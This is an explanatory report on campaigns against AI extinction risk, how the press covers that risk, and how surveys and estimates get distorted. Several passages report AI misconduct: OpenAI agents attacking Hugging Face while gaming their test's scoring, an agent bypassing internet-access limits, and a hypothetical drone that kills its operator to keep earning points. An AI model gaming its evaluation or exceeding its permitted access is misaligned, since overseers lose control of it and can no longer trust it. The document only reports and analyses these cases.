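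Trazzi turned to marches. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quoted his argument in March that once everyone agreed to a conditional pause, "we can enforce this pausing of AI". The condition addresses the companies' standard objection that stopping alone would only help a competitor. According to Financial Express, the group's website cites a January interview in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind responded to the idea of a collective pause with "I think so". His answer was encouraging for the campaign, but it was not a commitment, and there is no sign that the hunger strike prompted it.

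Members of Stop AI have gone beyond marching and blocked OpenAI's premises. Three of them chose to fight the resulting misdemeanour charges in court while admitting that they had disrupted the company's business. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that they wanted the trial to publicise their belief that AI may soon pass a point of no return. A trial can bring a small group several rounds of coverage, but court reporters mostly write about what the defendants did and whether it was legal.

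The same article also covered Stop AI's announcement on 22 November 2025 that Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted another member. The group said that the attack and his statements had made it fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. It added that it still cared about him. Stop AI made the warning public even though a small organisation has obvious reasons to keep such a fear private.

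After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, reporters asked about the suspect's contacts with campaigners. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) introduced both groups as facing questions about the attack. Stop AI replied that the suspect had joined its public online forum some months earlier and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When someone answered with a firm yes, he stopped taking part. If the group's own account is accurate, the forum was enforcing its rules, not encouraging an attack.

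Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Fortune that some members were anxious about being associated with the incident. She thought the incident made peaceful organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Her view is plausible but hard to test, and critics could reply that telling frightened people they are about to die may push a few of them towards violence, whatever the organisers intend. Pull the Plug also calls itself non-violent on its website, *Let People Control AI*.

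### One message or many?

Campaigners disagree about whether to build a broad alliance against AI companies or campaign only on the danger of extinction. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's international organisation, told the London marchers in February that people with very different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. Lurken thought that existing harms and less likely disasters need not compete for attention. The main argument for a broad alliance is that far more people worry about jobs or electricity bills than would ever march about superintelligence.

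The Future of Life Institute has taken this approach furthest. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans, including trade unionists, religious leaders and Trump supporters. The guests did not know who else was coming. The institute left out the technology companies, whose executives had attended its 2017 conference. Attack of the Fanboy retold The Verge's story under the headline *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which emphasized the secrecy and the odd mixture of guests. The meeting led to a declaration in March, which Hardin (2026) presented in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* as the goals of a new "pro-human" movement.

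On 15 September the institute held its Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long conference in a Washington auditorium. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* and WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), an NPR story, both led with Sanders and Bannon. These stories focused on the alliance, as coverage of the Statement on Superintelligence had.

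The speakers agreed on less than the headlines implied. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control", according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). His Republican neighbour Chip Roy talked about unemployment and the dignity of work, and wondered whether executives such as Amodei wanted a monopoly. Lori Trahan, another Democrat, had co-sponsored a bill requiring independent evaluation of frontier models, which would not by itself slow AI development.

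The "Freeze AI Now" protests of 20 October tested a broad alliance outside Washington. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions had founded the organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. It arranged walkouts in about 50 cities and on college campuses. Irreplaceable wanted AI development to stop until the public had a say in it, a share of the profits and protection from catastrophic risks. "Freeze" was also the slogan of the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported that about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

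Local outlets tied the call for an AI freeze to whichever concern was most familiar. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* got the demand wrong in its headline and first sentence, then stated it correctly in the second. Students in Florida were mainly concerned about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* began its interviews with a student who objected to cheating, and Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) quoted a teachers' leader who wanted "Schools, not screens". A week later, Portside used a photograph of the San Francisco protest to illustrate *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026), an article about a copyright lawsuit.

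The protesters really held the grievances that reporters described, but most could be remedied without reducing the risk of extinction. A company could pay illustrators, pipe in recycled water and keep chatbots out of schools while building superintelligence as fast as before. Much of the alliance would then have less reason to keep demanding a freeze. This seems to me the strongest objection to the broad approach, and the sponsors of the walkouts have not answered it.

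A narrow message can also drive people away. On the discussion site LessWrong, the organisers of a proposed march asked people to pledge to attend on the condition that 100,000 people pledged. A commenter on the post, *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, pointed out that many people oppose building superintelligence without accepting the claim, in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that everyone would die. The commenter, who shared this view, had pledged anyway but thought the march should ask supporters to agree with its demand, not with the book.

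In November PauseAI UK held a march in London under its own name. *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu carried by Yeni Safak, quoted three marchers. All three talked about extinction or superintelligence, and none mentioned water or art. Reporters apparently conveyed the message more faithfully when the march had only one. The crowd was probably at least as large as February's, although Coxon had made the subject famous by then.

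### What have the campaigns achieved?

Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller credited Coxon, saying that after Coxon's thread "suddenly the message clicks". PauseAI had spent three years making much the same argument. A week of news did more for the campaign than its protests had done to attract coverage. Foot's article also shows how warnings change as they spread. Its 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade" combines Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years with Coxon's much earlier date.

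Signing up is easier than marching, and the street protests stayed small. Reports of the same event often differed by a factor of two or more:

| Demonstration in 2026 | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Saturday 21 March | Campbell: dozens | Trazzi, the organiser: nearly 200 |
| San Francisco, Saturday 11 July | Hindustan Times: over 200 | Financial Express: about 400 |
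| San Francisco, Thursday 17 September | Torrez: about two dozen | Africanews: dozens |
| London, a weekend in November | Yeni Safak: hundreds | TASS: about 1,000 |

The last figure comes from a correspondent for the Russian state news agency TASS who was outside Downing Street, apparently at the same demonstration. It appeared in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, an article in Подмосковье сегодня, a newspaper for the Moscow region. The September march in San Francisco came nine days after Coxon's thread but was still much smaller than the one in July. Much of the difference is probably because it took place on a working day, but the turnout also shows that few of the people who saw the thread were willing to miss work to march. Pull the Plug chose a Saturday, 5 December, for its next national march, starting outside the BBC.

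None of the main demands has been met. No six-month pause followed the 2023 letter, a request that "Silicon Valley did not heed", according to Semafor. No government has banned superintelligence, and no group of companies has made the mutual promise that Trazzi wants. When the Statement on Superintelligence came out, "doomers" had lost their influence over American policymakers, according to Briefly. That had changed by the following September. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. But Speaker Mike Johnson had already ruled out a moratorium.

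Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, each time citing a security failure. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused work with its most capable models more widely. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites during the summer. Neither explanation involves protesters. Years of campaigning may have made a pause easier for executives to announce and for the public to understand, but it would be hard to show that campaigning changed OpenAI's decisions.

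Congress moved first on electricity bills, a concern that the broad alliance had brought in. WKNO reported that in the week of the Pro-Human Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from higher bills caused by data centres.

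## How much AI coverage is about extinction?

Extinction takes up a small share of AI news. Of the English-language articles that reported a harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024, about 7 per cent mentioned a threat to humanity's survival, while about half mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs or political deception. The articles that mentioned a threat to survival made up roughly 3 per cent of all articles about AI.

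### A count across 27 countries

These figures come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms ranging from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car", and obtained the addresses of about 1.2 million articles. To remove company and technical blogs, they kept only outlets on a published list of national news organisations. They also needed each outlet's political leaning, so they dropped any that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated on a left-to-right scale. This left 163,314 addresses, but because of paywalls and dead links they could retrieve only 42,853 articles, about a quarter.

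OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the reading. It first identified 32,439 articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each harm in a sentence, producing 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles, and assigned each sentence to one category.

The categories came partly from an existing classification of AI risks, which was based on government and company policies and did not include existential risk. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the sentences by hand and added categories when none fitted. They defined existential risk as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilisation. This is slightly broader than the usual definition because it includes collapses from which civilisation might recover.

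An article could mention several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent:

| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, politics, journalism) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, crime) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human contact) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (hateful, violent, sexual or abusive material) | 8.3% |
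| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth out of six categories, but the researchers had left out another six that GPT-4o identified less reliably. Among all 12, it ranked ninth by number of sentences.

These results bear on the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Discrimination appeared in 13.0 per cent of the articles and privacy in 13.6 per cent, each nearly twice the share that mentioned extinction. Extinction clearly had not pushed discrimination out of the news, though the count cannot show how many more articles about discrimination editors would have run if nobody had warned of extinction.

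The complaint is better supported for corporate power, the main concern of the researchers who objected to the pause letter in 2023. GPT-4o classified 1,647 sentences as existential and only 466 as being about concentrated power. It was bad at recognising sentences about power, but the hand-sorted sample also had fewer of these (22) than sentences about extinction (38).

### Seven per cent of what?

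The 7.24 per cent share for existential risk corresponds to about 1,181 articles. They make up 3.6 per cent of the 32,439 articles that described any effect of AI, and 2.8 per cent of the 42,853 that the researchers retrieved. The 7.24 per cent figure is the right one for comparing extinction with other reported dangers. The 2.8 per cent figure is better for describing AI news as a whole, although it may be slightly too low, because search terms such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system" probably brought in some articles that had little to do with AI.

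None of the three figures is the share of articles that are mainly about extinction. An article counted if GPT-4o found a single existential threat in it, so a feature on jobs would qualify if one paragraph mentioned such a threat. The 1,181 existential articles averaged 1.4 existential sentences each, while articles in the whole collection averaged 2.9 harms of all kinds. If the existential articles also averaged 2.9 harms, about half the harms they reported were not existential.

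GPT-4o also mislabelled some sentences. In the test against the hand-sorted sample, it found 95 per cent of the existential sentences, but a quarter of the sentences it labelled existential were not. It would therefore have counted about 48 where the researchers counted 38. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout the collection, the true share of articles would be nearer 5.7 per cent than 7.2. That correction may be too large, however, because the researchers classed 3.6 per cent of their sample as existential, almost the same as GPT-4o's 3.5 per cent for the full collection. A figure of 6 or 7 per cent seems reasonable.

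Some of the errors may come from a mistake in the instructions. The definition printed in the paper for "existential threats" concerns unequal access to AI and seems to have been copied from the category for ethical risks. GPT-4o evidently relied on the category's name, since it still found nearly all the right sentences. The rule of one category per sentence might instead have lowered the count of existential threats, because GPT-4o could have classified a warning about an AI-designed plague as violence and extremism.

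The sample has larger gaps that can't be corrected for. It contains only English-language articles and nothing from Latin America. The researchers excluded outlets rated as conspiracy sites or questionable sources, where apocalyptic stories may be more common. They also lost many articles from newspapers that charge for access. The New York Times is in the collection, but nobody knows whether the missing three-quarters of articles mentioned extinction more or less often than the quarter retrieved.

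### Differences between countries and political leanings

Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk most, in 9.0 per cent of the articles that reported a harm. The share in North America was 6.7 per cent, and African outlets had the lowest. (In their discussion, Allaham and colleagues rank existential risk fourth among the harms in European coverage, but their own percentages put it fifth.)

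Britain and Ireland supplied 87 per cent of the European articles, and Israel supplied more than nine-tenths of the Middle Eastern ones. Malta supplied more articles than either Germany or France, because more of its press publishes in English. The regional figures are therefore very weak evidence of what people read in German, French or Arabic. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, which may have raised the European figure, but the Middle East had the same share without a summit.

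Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of the articles about harms in right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent of those in left-wing outlets. The difference is modest, and the researchers did not report a test of whether it could be due to chance. Environmental harm appeared more often in left-wing outlets, at 2.4 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent in right-wing outlets. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated least biased reported fewer harms of nearly every kind.

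In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1 per cent of the articles in right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, the highest share for any group in the study. This is almost certainly a product of small numbers, since such outlets were barely present in that part of the sample. Three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

A second paper by the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles about harms from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They drew on the same database and the same months, so it is not an independent check. This time they used the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks compiled from 56 earlier classifications. The category closest to extinction is "AI system safety, failures and limitations":

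| Country | Articles reporting a harm | Share in the AI safety and failures category |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% |
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% |
| Britain | 2,114 | 18.9% |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% |

These shares are two to three times the existential share in the first paper, but they cover a much broader category, which includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests and systems that are merely unreliable or can't explain their decisions. Stories about these more ordinary faults probably account for most of the difference between the papers. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels far more often in the second paper, perhaps because broad categories are easier to apply, but that doesn't make its shares a better measure of how many stories are about extinction.

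In the six-country paper, Allaham and colleagues found that, within the safety category, right-wing American outlets concentrated on AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about weak safeguards and poor performance. They gave examples of this contrast but did not quantify it. Mentioning extinction also does not necessarily mean endorsing the concern. HotAir, the right-wing outlet with the most articles in the American sample, called the September 2026 march in San Francisco a "manufactured" panic.

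### Before and after ChatGPT

Both papers give totals for nearly three years, so they cannot show how the coverage changed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it. It covers 5,846 articles, found through Google, from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The number of articles rose more than sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

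They then ran every sentence that mentioned AI through a program that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a theft, and selected 19 kinds related to danger. The share of articles with at least one of these kinds rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. This is a loose measure of alarm, because a report of police using AI to catch a thief would qualify, as would many sentences containing the word "problem".

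To find out what the sentences meant, two of the researchers each read 400 of them. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third before the launch to about two-thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, but mentions of vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 per cent of the sentences.

Journalists seem to have reported more warnings about AI without using more apocalyptic language. Warnings became three times as common relative to everything else in the sentences about AI, while descriptions of catastrophe and killing did not change significantly.

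Ryazanov and colleagues also searched for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. The term often appears in arguments about extinction. About 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned it in both periods, but the total had grown so much that the number mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so readers would have come across the idea far more often.

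It is hard to know how much of the change ChatGPT caused. The second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, but only the first two days of reaction to the statement on extinction. Those events produced many headlines containing the word "warns". The researchers acknowledged that their method could not establish what caused the changes in language. The letter is at least as likely as the chatbot to have tripled the share of warnings.

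### Tone and drama

The change looks much weaker when researchers measure emotional tone. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. He had predicted that the tone would become more positive over those years, but it became slightly more negative. Language about the future became more hopeful, especially in centrist outlets. An article can be negative in tone and still hopeful about the future, for instance by criticising today's chatbots and then predicting that AI will cure diseases.

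Paluch found no general drop in tone when ChatGPT appeared, which is compatible with the rise in portrayals of AI as dangerous that Ryazanov and colleagues reported. He compared the month before the launch with the month after it, and the pause letter came almost three months after that period ended. His articles also had to contain the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so he would have missed stories that mentioned only ChatGPT.

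João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied the ideas in AI coverage by the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that the reporting was more "mediated technological drama" than hype. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over what AI will become, and journalists take part as well as report.

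All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, but the summary does not give a number for these comparisons. They neither confirm nor contradict the 7 per cent figure, because a theme can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small minority of articles.

Magalhães and Smit also found that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but left its direction open. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. A campaign's demand to stop AI sounds naive in an article that assumes AI is coming whatever anyone does. A reporter can therefore mention extinction often and still give readers the impression that nothing can prevent it.

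The studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Ryazanov and colleagues called the coverage after ChatGPT more cautious "and even alarmist", but they were describing danger in general, including fraud and cheating. Allaham and colleagues looked at which dangers appear most, and concluded that news organisations cared more about tangible present risks than about superintelligence. Warnings about AI can increase even if most of them concern something other than extinction. The two figures that come closest to measuring the extinction debate, 1.9 per cent of articles for artificial general intelligence and 2.8 per cent for existential risk, are also similar, although the researchers gathered their articles separately and searched for different things.

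### How a small share can fill the front pages

The 1,181 articles average about 35 a month across the 157 outlets that reported a harm, or one per outlet every four or five months. The rate is perhaps one per outlet each month after allowing for the articles that the researchers could not retrieve. Most readers would not notice so few articles if they were spread evenly, but coverage of extinction tends to come in bursts, when a famous person signs a letter or resigns.

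Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, or roughly 20 a week, and 36 of them mention extinction. If half of those 36 appear in two busy weeks, nine of the roughly 20 AI articles in each of those weeks mention extinction, which is nearly half. For the rest of the year, about one article every three weeks does. Most readers would remember the two busy weeks, although the share for the year is 3.6 per cent.

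A count of articles also ignores prominence. It gives the same weight to a front-page report and a review of a photo-editing app, although far more people see the first. It leaves out television and social media, where a single interview or thread can reach more people than hundreds of articles. Much of the other 96 or 97 per cent is business and product news that people who aren't interested in AI never open. Two people describing the same newspaper could therefore disagree about whether extinction was everywhere in the spring of 2023 or hardly covered.

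These studies all stop before 2025. Allaham and colleagues collected articles up to October 2024 and Paluch up to December 2024, so their figures do not include coverage of the bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the July 2026 letter or Coxon's thread. The number of articles that mentioned extinction must have jumped in September 2026. It is less clear whether the proportion rose as much, because reporters were also writing more about data centres, hacking and the companies' plans to sell shares. Three per cent may be a fair estimate for 2022 to 2024, but it can't be assumed to hold for 2026.

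## How do newsroom habits affect which warnings are reported, and how accurately?

These counts measure how often the press mentioned extinction, not how accurately it described the warnings. Many errors come from ordinary working habits. Reporters on deadline look for a list of prominent names, a single number, a memorable anecdote or an expert willing to give odds, and any of these can be genuine and still mislead readers about what experts think.

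### What does a signature mean?

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

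People signed the letter because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, saw the letter as the only way to get so much media coverage. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Most of the signatories' own worries were about nearer dangers, such as misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and people's attachment to chatbots. But James Koppel, who researches software quality, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

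Public discussion had largely treated the signatories as supporters of the whole letter, but few of those interviewed said they signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said people weigh up such a document and sign if they agree with it on average.

Will Knight reported the paper for Wired that August, under a headline saying that many who signed "Weren't Actually AI Doomers". The interviews support that, but they can't show how many of the letter's 50,000 signatories feared extinction. The paper was coursework without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people emailed had replied. The questionnaires had questions about whether a moratorium was necessary and whether AI would do more good than harm, but none about extinction. Signatories who didn't fear extinction were not being hypocritical, since the letter gave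 many reasons for a pause.

The same habit can merge different warnings. Directly below the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (September 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People might survive a loss of control, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why extinction is a separate and stronger claim. People live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so even a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would not cause extinction unless something also killed all the survivors.

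### Do half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction?

In March 2023, the New York Times published an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies had answered a survey, and that half of them put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10 per cent or more.

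AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent the survey in 2022 to people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Many of them had no connection with the leading companies. The essay's wording matches a question that only 162 of them answered, so "half" was about 80 people, not 350. Another 149 people answered a slightly different question, and their median (middle) estimate was 5 per cent. The claim did have some basis, because 48 per cent of the 559 people who answered a broader question gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

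AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers, or 15 per cent of those they contacted. They randomly gave many of them one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
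|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave higher estimates, as in 2022. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A reporter could therefore double the risk in a headline by choosing the narrower question.

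Grace and colleagues warned that such effects give reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. They described a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events gave far lower estimates. The averages also hide wide disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the mean on the first question was three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

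When the survey's results came out in January 2024, the headlines were variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They left out permanent disempowerment, which the question had included, and the more hopeful result that 68 per cent of respondents thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones.

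Scientific American interviewed several critics, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He had declined to take part in the survey because many questions seemed to him to come from a "doomer" perspective. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that somebody would build a machine better than people at every task. The question about AI's overall effects included this assumption, but the three about extinction did not. The assumption does not seem to have raised the estimates. On the question that included it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 41 to 51 per cent on the other three.

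Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to defend their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering the survey because its questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 DAIR reply, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also thought senior people with full inboxes would ignore the invitation, as she had. Others distrusted the survey because funders linked to effective altruism had supported AI Impacts.

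Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that people should know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that the question deserved at least one survey. She had also written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. Her team had kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried people, and had offered $50 for taking part. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the opinions of the 85 per cent who did not answer remain unknown.

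The magazine's own headline went too far in stating as fact that the survey exaggerates the risk. The line below it said only that the survey "may have been biased", and none of the critics the magazine quoted had shown that the estimates were too high.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when public interest was at its height. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the results unusually carefully. Its article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) says that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, and that 51 per cent of respondents across the three versions of the question gave a chance of at least 10 per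 cent.

The claim from 2023 is therefore close to the latest figures, if "AI researchers" means the roughly one in ten who replied. Portfolio reported the response rate and explained that the question also covered disempowerment. It added that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found researchers to survey. The answers were also more than 18 months old, so they did not reflect the incidents of 2026.

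In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent preferred slower progress and 38 per cent faster. The difference does not show a large change of mind, because AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an option.

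### A drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that in a simulation, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to fire. In his account, the operator sometimes refused, and the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

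The society included the story in a conference summary on its website. News sites found it there, and it spread around the world in the same week as the statement on extinction. In its first headline, Vice reported that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. Some readers missed the word "simulated" and thought a real person had died.

There had been no simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" that came from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The society added his correction to its summary, and Vice rewrote its headline.

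Reporters had some excuse, since a named officer in a relevant job had told the story at a professional conference. But most worked from the society's summary, and a call to the Air Force would have exposed the mistake before publication. The story also matched what people worried about alignment would expect, because the drone follows its scoring rule and defeats its owners' purpose. Norbert Wiener had invented similar examples in 1960. Hamilton's story illustrates the argument well as a thought experiment, but it isn't evidence that any machine has behaved that way.

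By 2026 reporters had a real incident to cover, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two outside organisations investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and the Czech technology site SMARTmania summarised their findings in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored and to game it. The incident is far better evidence than the drone story, though less dramatic because nobody died.

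### Why does the Terminator keep appearing?

In its heading for Hamilton's story, the Royal Aeronautical Society had asked whether Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, was already here. Other editors also referred to the films in headlines. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes a 2023 headline in which "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rise up "Like the Terminator!"

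Pictures of the Terminator's metal skeleton, or of similar armed robots, cause more trouble than written comparisons to the film. They suggest that AI would need a body, a gun and hatred of people to be dangerous, while the usual argument concerns software that pursues the wrong goal. They also make the argument easy to laugh at. Long before the pause letter, Max Tegmark wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that articles with such pictures neatly summarise the scenario that AI researchers do *not* worry about. Sceptics also dislike the pictures, because they make ordinary software look powerful and alive.

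Editors have little to photograph in a data centre or a training run. Since 2021, Better Images of AI has offered free alternatives to pictures of robots and glowing brains, but many newsrooms still use stock pictures. Scripps News illustrated *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) with a picture of AI and a human reaching out to each other, a much friendlier image than the headline suggests.

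It is hard to say how common Terminator pictures are. In her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) observed that British press stories about AI risk often refer to science fiction. But she closely analysed a small selection of articles from significant moments in the debate, so her work can't be used to estimate a frequency.

### When a guess looks like a measurement

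In September 2026 newspapers around the world printed Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next decade. Some coverage soon shortened that period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it, which reduces ten years to about four. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said the risk applied before the next football World Cup.

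The difference matters even if the estimate is only a guess. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the 2030 World Cup would be about 4 per cent.

The Irish Times also misattributed Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate. One article credited it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, apparently Jacob Coxon, who had resigned. Another, O'Connell (2026), *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, credited Coxon by name. The mistake is easy to make because Hubinger was replying to Coxon, but it could lead readers to think that two people had each arrived at 10 per cent.

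Other estimates lost their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the 70 per cent attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI to a report on the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto. It covered only the next three years, and only a world with no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about half but gave no period. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the average forecast from Metaculus, a site where users predict events. ("p(doom)" is industry slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.) Placed side by side, the figures turn out to answer different questions:

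| Who made the estimate | Chance | Period | What they were estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Ten years | Extinction caused by AI |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Three years | The same, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Not stated | Extinction caused by AI |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | 5% | Until 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause |
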